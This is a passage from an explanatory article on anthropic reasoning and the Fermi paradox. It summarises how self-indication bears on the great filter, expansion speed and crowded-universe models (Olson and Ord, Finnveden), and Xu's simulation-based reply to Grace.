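A high γ produces more civilizations like ours, but it also fills space sooner unless q or v is low. Olson and Ord give γ a wide log-uniform prior and sum over its possible values. Self-indication then divides the prior probability of each q by q, and that of each v by v³.

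If you initially think the highest practical speed of expansion is equally likely to be 10 percent or 90 percent of the speed of light, self-indication makes the lower speed 729 (9³) times as likely as the higher one, or 99.9 percent probable. The shift in q is smaller. If you initially think q is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.005, the lower value becomes 100 times as likely as the higher one.

Olson and Ord show that self-indication affects every independent part of q in the same way. If q is the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance that a survivor expands, self-indication lowers the estimates of both. So although a low q might have harmless causes, such as civilizations choosing to stay home, the estimated risk of extinction still rises, as long as that risk comes from dangers every civilization has to face.

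Olson and Ord propose testing this reasoning with spacecraft. If engineers find that very high speeds are practical over long distances, either the model or self-indication must be flawed, and the pessimism about q would lose its support. Searches of the sky that find no expanding civilizations weaken this test, because they reduce the predicted shift in v. A perfect search would cancel it completely. By their formula, even a search that could have noticed only one in ten of the visible expansions would cut the odds from 729:1 to about 7.5:1. Olson and Ord leave open how many expansions astronomers would already have noticed. If Hanson is right that an expansion would stand out without a special search, most of the prediction about speed no longer holds, but the shift in q remains. In the model, that shift disappears only if humanity begins to expand.

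### Crowded space and simulated observers

Self-indication leads to a late filter only if q can be extremely low. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019) reaches a different conclusion because it assumes that at least one civilization in 10,000 expands between galaxies. It starts by comparing three rates at which civilizations might arise, using 10^22 stars in the observable universe. If a civilization arose once per 10^10 stars, there would be 10^12 of them, and some would almost certainly have reached us. At once per 10^20 stars, there would be about 100, which the absence of visible aliens does not clearly rule out. At once per 10^30 stars, we would almost certainly be alone. Self-indication favors the second rate over the third by 10^10 to 1.

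In Finnveden's fuller model, other expanding civilizations would on average take 95 percent of the space humanity could reach before anyone from Earth arrived. The filter is then mostly early, and just weak enough to let through a few expanding civilizations that we cannot yet see. Finnveden sets aside a stronger late filter, without arguing that it is impossible, because the main concern is what humanity should do, and a civilization with almost no chance of expanding has little influence on the distant future.

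Finnveden adds that some decision theories recommend acting in the same way without changing any probabilities. If many civilizations make the same choice for the same reasons, each choice has effects in many places, so it makes sense to give more weight to the case where civilizations are common. This reasoning could guide our actions, but it isn't evidence that civilizations are common.

Self-indication also doesn't always favor a crowded universe, according to a comment on the post. It counts only observers in our exact situation, so it favors, by 2 to 1, a theory in which Earth is certain to have life and every other planet is certain to be lifeless over one in which each planet has a 50 percent chance of life. The first theory is implausible because it has to single out Earth, but self-indication does not count against it.

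Xu, drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, replies to Grace that a late filter does not give the largest number of observers in our apparent situation. A civilization that expanded across space might run simulations of earlier civilizations. If it used even a small part of its resources for this, the simulated people who seemed to live on a planet like ours could vastly outnumber the real ones. In Xu's example, self-indication favors this possibility over a late filter by a trillion to one. People who accept self-indication should then conclude that they are probably in a simulation run by a civilization that expanded. That would give them no reason to expect a late filter for civilizations outside the simulation.

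The reply assumes that simulated people could be conscious and that expanding civilizations would want to create them. Either assumption could be false, but self-indication gives so much weight to large numbers of observers that even a small chance of both being true could dominate the result. Xu does not endorse self-indication, and the conclusion that we live in a simulation could just as well be a reason to reject self-indication. Without it, Grace's argument would have to rely on self-sampling or another principle. Our existence would then no longer favor a high p over a low p if both would have produced observers somewhere.
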